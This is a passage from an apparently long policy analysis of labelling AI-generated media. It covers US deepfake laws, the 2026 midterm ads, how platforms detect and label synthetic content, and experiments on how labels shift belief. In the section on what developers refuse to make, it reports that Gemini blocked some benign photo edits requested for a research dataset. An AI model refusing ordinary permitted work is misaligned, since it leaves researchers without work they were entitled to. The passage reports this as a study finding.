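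An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, has made this argument against each federal step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House followed the order with a legislative framework in March. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. None of these is a statute. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without one, and Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

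The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve rules for deployers and users, which should protect New York's law and most election deepfake laws. Rules that make developers mark their output are more likely to be blocked if courts read "risk transparency" broadly, but a mark on a picture doesn't disclose the model's risks. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive.

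The NO FAKES Act of 2026, which would give people control over digital replicas of themselves, would override state law differently. According to Steptoe's summary, it would displace state laws on digital replicas except for claims that already existed on 2 January 2025. More recent state laws could be vulnerable if they rely on newer claims over digital replicas. This bill has not passed either.

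### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first large test of state disclosure laws. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and at least $80 million had been spent on them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

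Nobody appears to have published how many of the 220 videos a disclosure law covered. The 70% therefore measures how often campaigns left the label off, and some or even most of the unlabelled videos may have been legal. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures. An advertisement may run in a state without a law, or outside the period the law covers. It may also use AI too lightly to deceive anyone. Rogelberg's examples range from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

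Texas's 2019 statute does not require a label on a fake video, and it applies only within 30 days of an election. A campaign could publish a convincing fake in September, before a November election, without breaking the law.

Non-compliance is probably part of the problem too. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported in September that state laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures, and that some fakes were more obvious than others. To count how many videos broke the law, someone would have to check where and when each one ran and what it showed, then apply that state's definition. If the definition depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, two careful people could reach different totals.

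### The five test items under American rules

The comparison uses AB 2839 as the legislature wrote it, although the court's order now prevents California from enforcing it against the plaintiffs. The AI Labeling Act is a bill and has not become law.

| Item | Would AB 2839 apply? | Would the AI Labeling Act require a label and mark? |
|---|---|---|
| AI cartoon | No | Unclear if it looks hand-drawn |
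| Real valley with AI-made clouds | No | Only if the new sky materially changes the meaning |
| Realistic clip of an invented flood | Only if it concerns an election | Yes |
| Influencer's authorised clone selling skincare | No | Yes |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | No | No |

Read literally, the federal bill could require a label on the cartoon, even though nobody would take it for a recording. The bill's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that generative AI did not make the content, and someone might well think that an artist drew a skilful cartoon by hand. However, its instructions to the working group refer to content that is "realistic enough", which suggests that the drafters had photographs and film in mind.

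AB 2839 would normally not cover the flood clip because the law deals with elections. It could apply if the clip showed a polling station under water and was likely to undermine confidence in the election result.

Under the federal bill, the result for the clone is the same whether or not the influencer consented to it. AB 2839 required candidates to add a disclaimer to deceptive deepfakes of themselves, so her consent would not have been enough if she were running for office and used the clone in her campaign.

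## How developers and platforms classify content

The United States has no general federal duty to label AI content, so most AI labels Americans see exist because platforms chose to apply them. The same few companies serve most European users. They disclose little about how they detect AI content, but their policies and several outside tests show the usual process. Software checks the file for marks, and the uploader answers a question about AI. If neither step gives a clear answer, a classifier estimates whether the content is AI-generated, and reviewers look at a few of the hard cases. The platform then picks a label and decides whether to show the post to fewer people or remove it.

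On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city. The post went unlabelled and drew more than 700,000 views. Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse identified a near-identical clip from TikTok as AI-generated. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a March 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes how Meta handled the post.

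### What developers refuse to make

AI developers often make the first judgement about whether an image could deceive. Their tools commonly refuse to produce realistic images of real people in some situations, or without those people's consent. Such a refusal works like a harm-conditional labelling rule, except that it blocks the image instead of labelling it. The developer has to assume that a convincing likeness could deceive or injure someone, because nobody has written a caption yet.

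Output filters can be too broad. To build *FragFake*, a dataset of edited photographs, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write instructions for adding or replacing objects in 1,600 ordinary pictures. Google's Gemini, one of the four editing models they used, blocked some of these edits.

Rules that protect real people's likenesses give developers no reason to refuse requests for images or videos of invented people. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten widely used AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street, and got 17 files. On the European Commission's reading, a business that published one of these files might still have to label it as a deep fake.

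Developers also decide how visible their marks are. Five of the ten tools put a visible watermark on the picture or clip. Gemini's is a small symbol in the bottom-right corner, which many viewers may not recognise.

### Reading the marks

Marks can show which tool made a file but not what viewers will believe about it, and platforms look for different marks. YouTube and TikTok each check for output from their own AI tools and for C2PA metadata. Instagram looks for output from Meta's tools and for industry-standard signals. X applies some labels automatically but does not say what method it uses. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced that it was also testing invisible watermarks.

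When the Haifa clip appeared, Meta could automatically read marks only on still images. A video received a label if the uploader declared it or if Meta's policy staff stepped in, and neither happened.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well platforms read marks by uploading their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (videos only) and checking for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Excluding Luma's two files, which carried a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, they had labelled 34 of 52, or about 65%.

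Indicator, an online publication, had already run two larger tests. In the first, in autumn 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. For the second, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Files that went unlabelled in September |
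|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | Both from Kling; Luma's video |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | All from OpenAI, Luma and Runway; one each from Adobe and Kling |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | All from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma and Meta |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | Videos from Grok, Kling and OpenAI |

The September test was small, with one prompt and one new account per platform, so a single file changes each percentage substantially. Still, Instagram's improvement is probably real. It labelled all five files from the three developers that Indicator had tested, and six of the eight videos overall, so Meta was no longer labelling only still images.

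TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods but missed both OpenAI files, which carried it. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although IPTC had reported in the spring that YouTube labelled everything Indicator made with OpenAI's models. Companies also use different marks. In March, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, because Meta had marked them with a different metadata field.

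When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone, though OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still find theirs. Only TikTok consistently added a new mark recording its own label. Someone who saves a labelled clip from one platform and posts it on another may therefore give the second platform less evidence than the first one had.

### Asking the uploader

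Platforms ask uploaders different questions about their posts, and each platform receives only the answer to its own question, even if the uploader knows more.

| Platform | What uploaders must declare | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered with AI; AI music that is the main focus of a video | Unrealistic content; minor edits such as beauty filters; cloning one's own voice for voice-overs or dubs |
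| TikTok | AI-generated or significantly edited content that shows realistic-looking people or scenes | Content that does not look realistic |
| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, made or altered digitally; since the December 2026 announcement, realistic AI images too | Obviously unreal content; minimally edited images |
| X | Nothing, as its label is optional | Everything, though X bans some kinds of synthetic and manipulated media |

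The three mandatory rules apply only to realistic content, so they all cover the invented flood but not an AI cartoon. They differ over edits made without AI. In April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic material made with any editing tool. The current version, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, covers only material made with AI, so a realistic tornado built in ordinary animation software no longer needs a declaration on YouTube. TikTok's rule also covers significant edits made without AI.

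The words "meaningfully" and "significantly" make classification depend partly on whether content could deceive. YouTube exempts edits that are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers about what happened. TikTok's (2024) definition of significant editing included showing people doing or saying things they did not. TikTok described the threshold for compulsory disclosure as one of its challenges, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*.

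The threshold is difficult to apply to the valley with AI-made clouds. YouTube requires creators to declare altered footage of a real place, such as AI-made extra footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel advertisement, but it exempts an AI backdrop that simulates a moving car. A new sky could fall under either rule, so the filmmaker has to guess what viewers would conclude from it.

Realism is also an imperfect measure of harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues found clearly stylised images of politicians that could cause harm, although no viewer would mistake them for recordings.

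Uploaders still supply many of the labels, including 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok in the same study. YouTube says it may remove videos by people who repeatedly fail to declare AI use, or suspend those people from its revenue-sharing programme. The Oversight Board urged Meta to publish its own penalties, which suggests that Meta's users could not easily find out what they risked.

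### Running a classifier

If a file has no mark and the uploader declares nothing, the platform can estimate from the content itself whether it is synthetic. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced the detection system that has done this since May. Creators can usually remove a label that the system has applied by mistake, but a dishonest creator can use the same option to remove a correct one. Creators cannot remove labels based on C2PA metadata or YouTube's own tools, or labels that a reviewer has applied. China's three grades of notice rank the evidence in a broadly similar way.

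Platforms publish no error rates for these systems, so the best evidence comes from researchers' tests of other detectors. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) tested 16 open methods without adapting them. The best averaged about 75% accuracy and the worst 37.5%, and no method was best on every kind of image. A platform can train its own detector on far more material, so its results may be much better.

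Saving and compressing an image can change whether a detector classifies it as real or AI-generated. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a test of its detector, developed on 186,527 images, on pictures that had gone through eight different sequences of saving and compression. The typical image's score hardly changed, but a third of the images crossed the threshold between "real" and "AI" in at least one version.

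### Footage that is mostly real

Partly edited material is the hardest for a classifier, because most of it came from a camera. In July 2024 someone altered a few small patches of an Associated Press photograph of Secret Service agents protecting Donald Trump after an assassination attempt, so that the agents appeared to smile. The edit reversed the photograph's meaning, and some people took the picture as proof that the attack had been staged.

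*Seeing the Edit* (2026) found that detectors built for fully generated images performed close to chance on photographs with AI edits. The detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* classified 96 of 100 edited images as real. Video is also difficult because a longer genuine clip can contain a few generated seconds. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments hidden in compilation videos.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that detectors can learn to identify AI-edited pictures without examining the edited object. Many editing tools process the whole picture even if they change only one object, which leaves a faint trace everywhere that a detector can learn to find. Two detectors trained on ordinary AI edits were more than 97% accurate on such pictures. When the researchers removed the trace outside the edited area, no detector trained this way scored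 much above 60%.

OCPL reports a widely quoted drop in commercial detectors' accuracy, from 91% on fully generated images to 55% on real images partly edited by AI. One source for a figure of 55 is Sun and colleagues, who found that Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, caught 55 of 100 edited images. They did not run the matching test on fully generated images, so the 91% must come from elsewhere. The pair probably comes from the experiment that removed the trace, in which case the 91% would describe ordinary AI edits instead of fully generated images. Either way, 55% is poor, but it applies to particular detectors and edits.

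Detectors trained for the task do much better. Sun and colleagues trained a general image-and-text model on edited pictures, and it then distinguished edited pictures from unedited ones with 98% to 99% accuracy on average. It named the altered object about 70% to 77% of the time. But its training and test images came from the same four editing tools, and the edits only added or replaced objects. The paper leaves background changes to future work, so these results do not cover the valley's new sky.

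Even a perfect detector of AI edits would not settle which edits deserve a label. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested commercial detectors on edited photographs and asked their makers about the results. ScamAI's representative said that the company classifies a real picture as manipulated if it has any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to flag only fully generated or heavily edited images. The two companies can therefore classify the same picture differently even when both detectors work as intended.

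*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set drawn from images that circulated online, notes that a watermark or caption can help a model recognise a fabrication even when the scene looks plausible. Platforms receive the whole post, so they have this information.

### Sending hard cases to reviewers

Human reviewers can consult news reports, look at the account's history and ask whether the event happened, though they are scarce. The Chinese platform Rednote says it has a huge team of reviewers, but OCPL puts the platform's volume at more than nine million posts a day.

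In the Haifa case, six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a reviewer. A misinformation classifier put it in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but no fact-checker reviewed it. The Oversight Board notes that this was not unusual, because Meta flags more material than fact-checkers can review. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board took up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

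Experienced reviewers with plenty of time also disagree. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that pairs of annotators using a detailed codebook gave the same answer on 79% to 98% of the main questions before discussing their differences. After correcting for chance, the researchers rated this agreement as moderate to substantial. The annotators often had trouble deciding whether partly generated clips and videos with several segments counted as deep fakes.

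### Choosing the label

Meta has three labels for manipulated media. "AI Info" is a process label, which Meta can add automatically. "High Risk" is a harm label for digitally created or altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. "High Risk AI" also requires reliable evidence that AI was involved. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two High Risk labels, so the labels that address deception depend on scarce staff. The Oversight Board ruled that the Haifa video should have had a High Risk AI label and told Meta to use such labels much more often.

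In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", relying on industry-standard signals in the files. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* described how photographers soon found the label on their own pictures after tiny edits, including minor changes in Photoshop. The signal showed that an AI tool had been used on the file, but "Made with AI" suggested that AI had made the whole picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content that people had either made or edited with AI, according to its own account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

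The new wording is no longer false on a retouched portrait, but it is equally accurate on a wholly invented scene, so viewers learn less from it. Its placement can also make it less useful. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

Harm labels would be easier to apply at scale if software could go by a post's topic, but TikTok's warnings on COVID-19 videos show that this can mislabel posts. Sekwenz cites a study in which 37.3% of the videos examined contained benign information but carried a warning, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information and had none. These rates do not apply to deepfakes, because the study covered medical claims and predates the current AI labels. Labelling deepfakes by topic would still cause the same kind of error, because a label triggered by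 the word "flood" would appear on genuine flood reports as well as invented ones.

### Removing posts and limiting their reach

Labelling a post does not necessarily affect how many people see it. YouTube says that disclosure alone does not change how a video is recommended or whether it can earn money. When the Oversight Board decided the Haifa case, Meta did not automatically demote posts with manipulated-media labels, although people who tried to share one might see a warning. Some Board members wanted Meta to reduce the reach of posts with High Risk AI labels. The policy Meta announced in December instead limits the reach of realistic AI posts without a label, which gives uploaders a reason to declare AI use.

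Some content is banned whether or not it has a label. In 2024 TikTok prohibited AI content that showed fake crisis events or used the likeness of private adults without their permission. Its rules, according to a July 2026 copy at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, ban AI content that misleads about matters of public importance. To apply that rule, TikTok has to judge whether content is true as well as whether AI made it. Meta removed the Haifa clip because of the accounts behind it. After the Board asked questions, Meta investigated the page and disabled three administrators' accounts for breaking rules on spam, false identity and account integrity, which also removed the page and its posts.

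The EU database of moderation decisions is a poor guide to how often platforms label synthetic media. Sekwenz counted about 130 million removals of synthetic media in it and 1.42 million labels, but these entries are statements by platforms, not unique posts, and about 98% come from Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram and X seem to use the "synthetic media" tag at all. TikTok reported in November 2025 that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos worldwide, roughly 900 times the number of labels in Sekwenz's count. The database does show that Meta reports many more removals than labels.

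### How many deepfakes end up with a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often AI labels appear on real posts. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to collect posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with 15 search terms on subjects such as war, floods and politicians and five on AI itself. After removing duplicates and older posts, they had 10,722. AI labels appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. These figures don't show what share of AI-made posts were labelled, because the number of AI-made posts in the sample is unknown.

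Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 to be deepfakes under the Commission's criteria. Of the 400 sampled posts that came from the searches on risky subjects, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the numbers for single platforms are too small to rank the platforms.

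Posts found through AI-related terms had labels much more often. People who write "AI" in a caption are presumably more willing to disclose its use and less likely to strip out the marks. Uploaders of unlabelled deepfakes on risky subjects probably include more people who would prefer viewers not to know the content is synthetic. The deepfakes in the sample, labelled and unlabelled together, had a median of 160,000 views.

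Labelling has probably improved. Most earlier audits found that platforms labelled no more than half of AI posts and relied largely on uploaders. Platforms now apply more of the labels themselves. On YouTube, the labelled share rose sharply among videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, soon after YouTube introduced its new detection system.

The 33% may overstate the platforms' performance, because the annotators counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it, and both they and the platforms' software may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that the annotators judged unclear or free of manipulation carried a platform's AI label. Either the platforms had evidence the annotators couldn't see, such as metadata, or those labels were mistakes.

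## What missing and mistaken labels cost

A missing label does harm only to the extent that a label would have changed what people believe. Researchers have tested the effect of labels mainly in online surveys, where people judge mock social media posts shown with or without a label. Labels usually lower belief in a post modestly, and also change how people judge true posts and posts without a label.

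Whether a label is mistaken can depend on the rule that requires it. Labelling a harmless AI cartoon "AI-generated" is correct if the rule covers all synthetic media, but it is a false positive if the rule covers only harmful media. Putting the same label on a genuine photograph is an error under any rule.

### How much labels change belief

The five-country survey on label wording tested how people understand the terms, not whether labels change their minds. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, each of more than 5,100 people judged one term. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" greatly changed which content people thought the term covered. "Synthetic", "edited" and "not real" did not very clearly suggest either AI or deception. Chinese speakers took "artificial" to imply human involvement, while speakers of English, Portuguese and Spanish took it to imply automation.

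Wittenberg and colleagues tested how labels affect belief with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Some people saw a label below the image, and a control group saw none. Everyone then did unrelated tasks before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

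*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) used a more varied feed. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, and a control group saw no labels. Participants judged whether each event had really happened.

| Study | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
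|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment (3,223 people) | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| | "False" | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment (4,356 people) | AI disclosure plus a warning that the image could mislead | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (877 people) | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
| | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. Falls of 0.14 and 0.27 standard deviations are small to medium effects. If the answers followed a bell curve, the first would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and the second to about the 39th.

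The American results suggest that a harm label can work better than a process label, since "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-Generated". The German study found no such difference, but its "Misleading" label came with a sentence explaining that AI had generated the media. The study therefore compared AI disclosures with and without a warning, so it is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

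Believing a post less does not always mean sharing it less. In both American experiments, the "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect on how likely people said they were to share the post, but the "Manipulated" and "False" labels reduced it. A platform that mainly wants to slow the spread of fakes may therefore get little from a process label alone.

Labels on text have similar effects. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar drop, with few wider effects, in a sample of British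 adults more representative of the population than the usual paid volunteers.

Other studies have found less benefit from labels. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that labels on political images changed people's views on whether AI had made the image but not on whether it was true. In a study of science posts with more than 400 participants, reported by The Debrief, AI labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. This is one fairly small study, but Wittenberg and colleagues could not have found a loss of credibility for true posts, because every image they tested was misleading.

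### True claims and unlabelled posts

The most informative experiment on this point varied both the picture and the claim. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues had 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge 24 posts each (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026). Half the posts used human-made pictures, split evenly between true and false claims, and the other half used AI-made pictures with both kinds of claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture. For the last group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the pictures, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones did.

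| Post | Effect of seeing labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | People were better at recognising that the claim was false |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed the claim |
| False claim, human-made picture | More people believed the claim |
| True claim, human-made picture | No significant change |

People seem to have taken the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. They judged 84.9% of false AI posts correctly when the posts were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't, but losses on other posts slightly outweighed this small gain. On a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing, the score fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. That drop was only just statistically significant.

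The overall result also depends on the mix of posts. In the survey, half the AI pictures illustrated false claims. Labels would do better in a feed where most AI pictures were deceptive, and worse in one where most illustrated true stories.

The third row matters for the real flood photograph with a false caption because labels on *other* posts made this kind of deception more believable.

When some pictures are labelled, people infer that unlabelled ones are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' study, seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled posts by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the effect on labelled posts. Part of this increase is welcome, because it was clear for real news photographs but too small to distinguish from chance for unlabelled AI images.

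On the study's scale from zero to one, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.091, and seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled posts by about 0.019. If this spillover raised belief in unlabelled fakes by the same amount, a rough calculation suggests that labels would still lower average belief in fakes as long as more than about 17% of them were labelled. The 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured is above that level. But the calculation assumes the spillover stays the same however many labels people see, and it leaves out real photographs with false captions.

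Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found little spillover overall. They suggest that labels made later unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This may reconcile the studies, since which effect is stronger may vary with the feed, the topic and the viewer.

### When a label is missing

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) measured how much warnings reduce the influence of deepfakes, in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video of a fictional local official apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Depending on their group, they saw a genuine recording of an actor, a face-swapped deepfake, or a control version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

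In the second experiment, 86.5% of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning thought the official was guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 47.1% of those told beforehand that it was a deepfake and 10.4% of the control group. Leaving out the warning therefore raised the figure by about 39 percentage points, but even with the warning it was about 37 points higher than in the control group. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so these figures are approximate, but the third experiment gave a similar picture with a different deepfake, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The warning cut the share who believed her confession from 87.5% to 56%.

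Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the video's influence. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that people may have treated the clip as part of a story they were supposed to judge. In a related study, an alleged witness in a deepfake accused someone of a crime. Giving viewers extra reasons to doubt the witness did not strengthen the warning, according to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*.

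The harm caused by a false negative is therefore only the part that a label would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the clip does. The spillover adds to this harm, because labels on many other posts in a feed can make people trust an unlabelled fake more.

Missing labels may also damage trust in the labelling system. Most people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey expected users to lose confidence if they discovered AI pictures without labels, even if this happened rarely. Even perfect labelling might not prevent that loss, since 67% of the participants who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures.

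### When a label is mistaken

The most direct harm of a false positive is that people disbelieve something true. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants received the deepfake warning before watching the genuine confession. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. With the vegan influencer, the fall was much smaller, from 83.3% to 78.9%, and could be due to chance.

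A newspaper can lose readers in the same way. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the picture and label made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when it was a real photograph. The experiment assigned pictures and labels but not beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its photographs.

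Viewers may not be able to correct for a wrong label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between a label that changes what people report about a face and one that changes how they see it. People who distrust a label can set aside its effect on the opinion they report, but they can't correct for a change in perception that they never noticed.

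The effect on creators is harder to measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies suggesting that engagement with labelled content could decline. That differs from the survey answers about sharing, perhaps because people don't predict their own behaviour well. In experiments with 760 people on simulated Bilibili and TikTok posts, Gong, Peng and colleagues (*The paradox of AI content labeling*, 2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. China's notices that a post "may be" or "is suspected of being" AI-generated seem open to this problem, although the study did not test them.

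Creators also worry about stigma. A producer of finance content who had used AI to extend magazine images told LeeYouk and Karahalios that a label might make viewers think AI had made the whole post and scroll past. An artist described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. These are two accounts, but LeeYouk and Karahalios also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Users who objected to Meta's "Made with AI" label saw it as a punishment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*.

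The stigma can also lead to missing labels. If creators lose followers when they honestly declare synthetic media, fewer will declare it, and the platform then has to rely more on classifiers.

Labels seem to do less harm to entertainment than to news. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) summarises research in which labels lowered the perceived quality and credibility of news but did not significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light AI content, such as funny videos. Their earlier submission to the EU's AI Office, *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2* (2025), cites a study in which labels on AI-made political parodies improved viewers' understanding and enjoyment. That is some evidence against Judge Mendez's view of disclaimers on parody, though the disclaimer he ruled on was unusually large.

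### Denying real footage

A mistaken label can also help someone escape responsibility. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim the video is a deepfake, and the claim is more plausible because people know that convincing fakes exist. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. If a platform has wrongly labelled the video "AI-generated", the politician can point to the label as evidence.

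The politician's supporters could try to get the genuine footage labelled as synthetic. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, note that researchers have forged watermarks so that detectors classify genuine human work as synthetic. If supporters forged a watermark on the footage, a platform that automatically turns every watermark into a visible label would discredit it.

Real footage can become less convincing even when viewers don't mistake it for a fake. Clark and Lewandowsky gave some viewers only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. This did not make them more likely to think the genuine confession was fake, but their average rating of the official's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. They recommend avoiding such general warnings. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe a related problem in coverage of wars and disasters, where dramatic synthetic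 pictures can raise expectations so much that authentic ones look unimpressive.

One of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups worried that wrong labels on old photographs could lead people to question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other participants thought that wrong labels on real pictures were less serious, since people can often find other pictures of the same event. That is reasonable for a flood in a large city, which thousands of people may film, but much less so for a crime that only one witness recorded.

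### When a label is worth applying

A simple rule can balance missing labels against mistaken ones. Let p be the probability that a post will mislead people, C_m the harm that a missing label would have prevented, and C_f the harm done by labelling a post that would not have misled anyone.

If the platform leaves the label off, its expected cost is p × C_m. If it applies the label, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Labelling is better when the second amount is smaller:

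(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

Adding p × C_f to both sides gives C_f < p × (C_f + C_m), so the platform should label when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a missing label is nine times as bad as a mistaken one. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants which error was worse, 47.5% said they were equally bad, 33.6% chose the missing label and 17.4% the mistaken one. Public opinion therefore leans towards a threshold somewhat below 50%.

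The flood clip and the cartoon show how the rule works, using invented numbers. Suppose a convincing fake flood does 300 units of harm and a label prevents a sixth of it, about the proportion by which labels reduced wrong answers on false AI posts in the same survey, so C_m is 50. Suppose also that a mistaken label on real flood footage does 10 units of harm.

| | Realistic flood clip | AI cartoon |
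|---|---|---|
| Probability that it misleads (p) | 60% | 1% |
| Cost of a missing label (C_m) | 50 | 1 |
| Cost of a mistaken label (C_f) | 10 | 2 |
| Threshold | 17% | 67% |
| Expected cost without a label | 30 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost with a label | 4 | 1.98 |
| Decision | Label | No label |

A label on the cartoon would do little harm, but it would prevent even less. The decision on the flood clip is less certain than it looks in the table. If water is rising and residents might ignore genuine footage because of a wrong label, C_f could be 100. The threshold would then be 67%, so the platform should not label a clip with a 60% chance of being misleading. But a fake could also send rescuers to the wrong street, which would raise C_m and bring the threshold back down. Both errors do more harm in an emergency, so a quick human check is more useful than a fine adjustment of the threshold.

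The rule uses p, the probability that a post misleads, whereas an AI detector estimates the probability that AI made it. Even if a detector gives a 99% probability that AI made the cartoon, p would still be about 1%. To estimate p, the platform also has to consider how realistic the content is, what the caption claims and who is likely to see it.

The rule also explains why a law can reasonably require hidden marks on all synthetic media but visible labels on only some of it. A hidden mark on a harmless cartoon does viewers no harm, so C_f is close to zero and so is the threshold. The other drawbacks of hidden marks, such as the risk to privacy, don't depend on whether the cartoon misleads anyone.

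### One million posts

Even a good classifier will make many mistakes if misleading posts are rare. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts. AI made 200,000 of them, and 10,000 of those AI-made posts could mislead.

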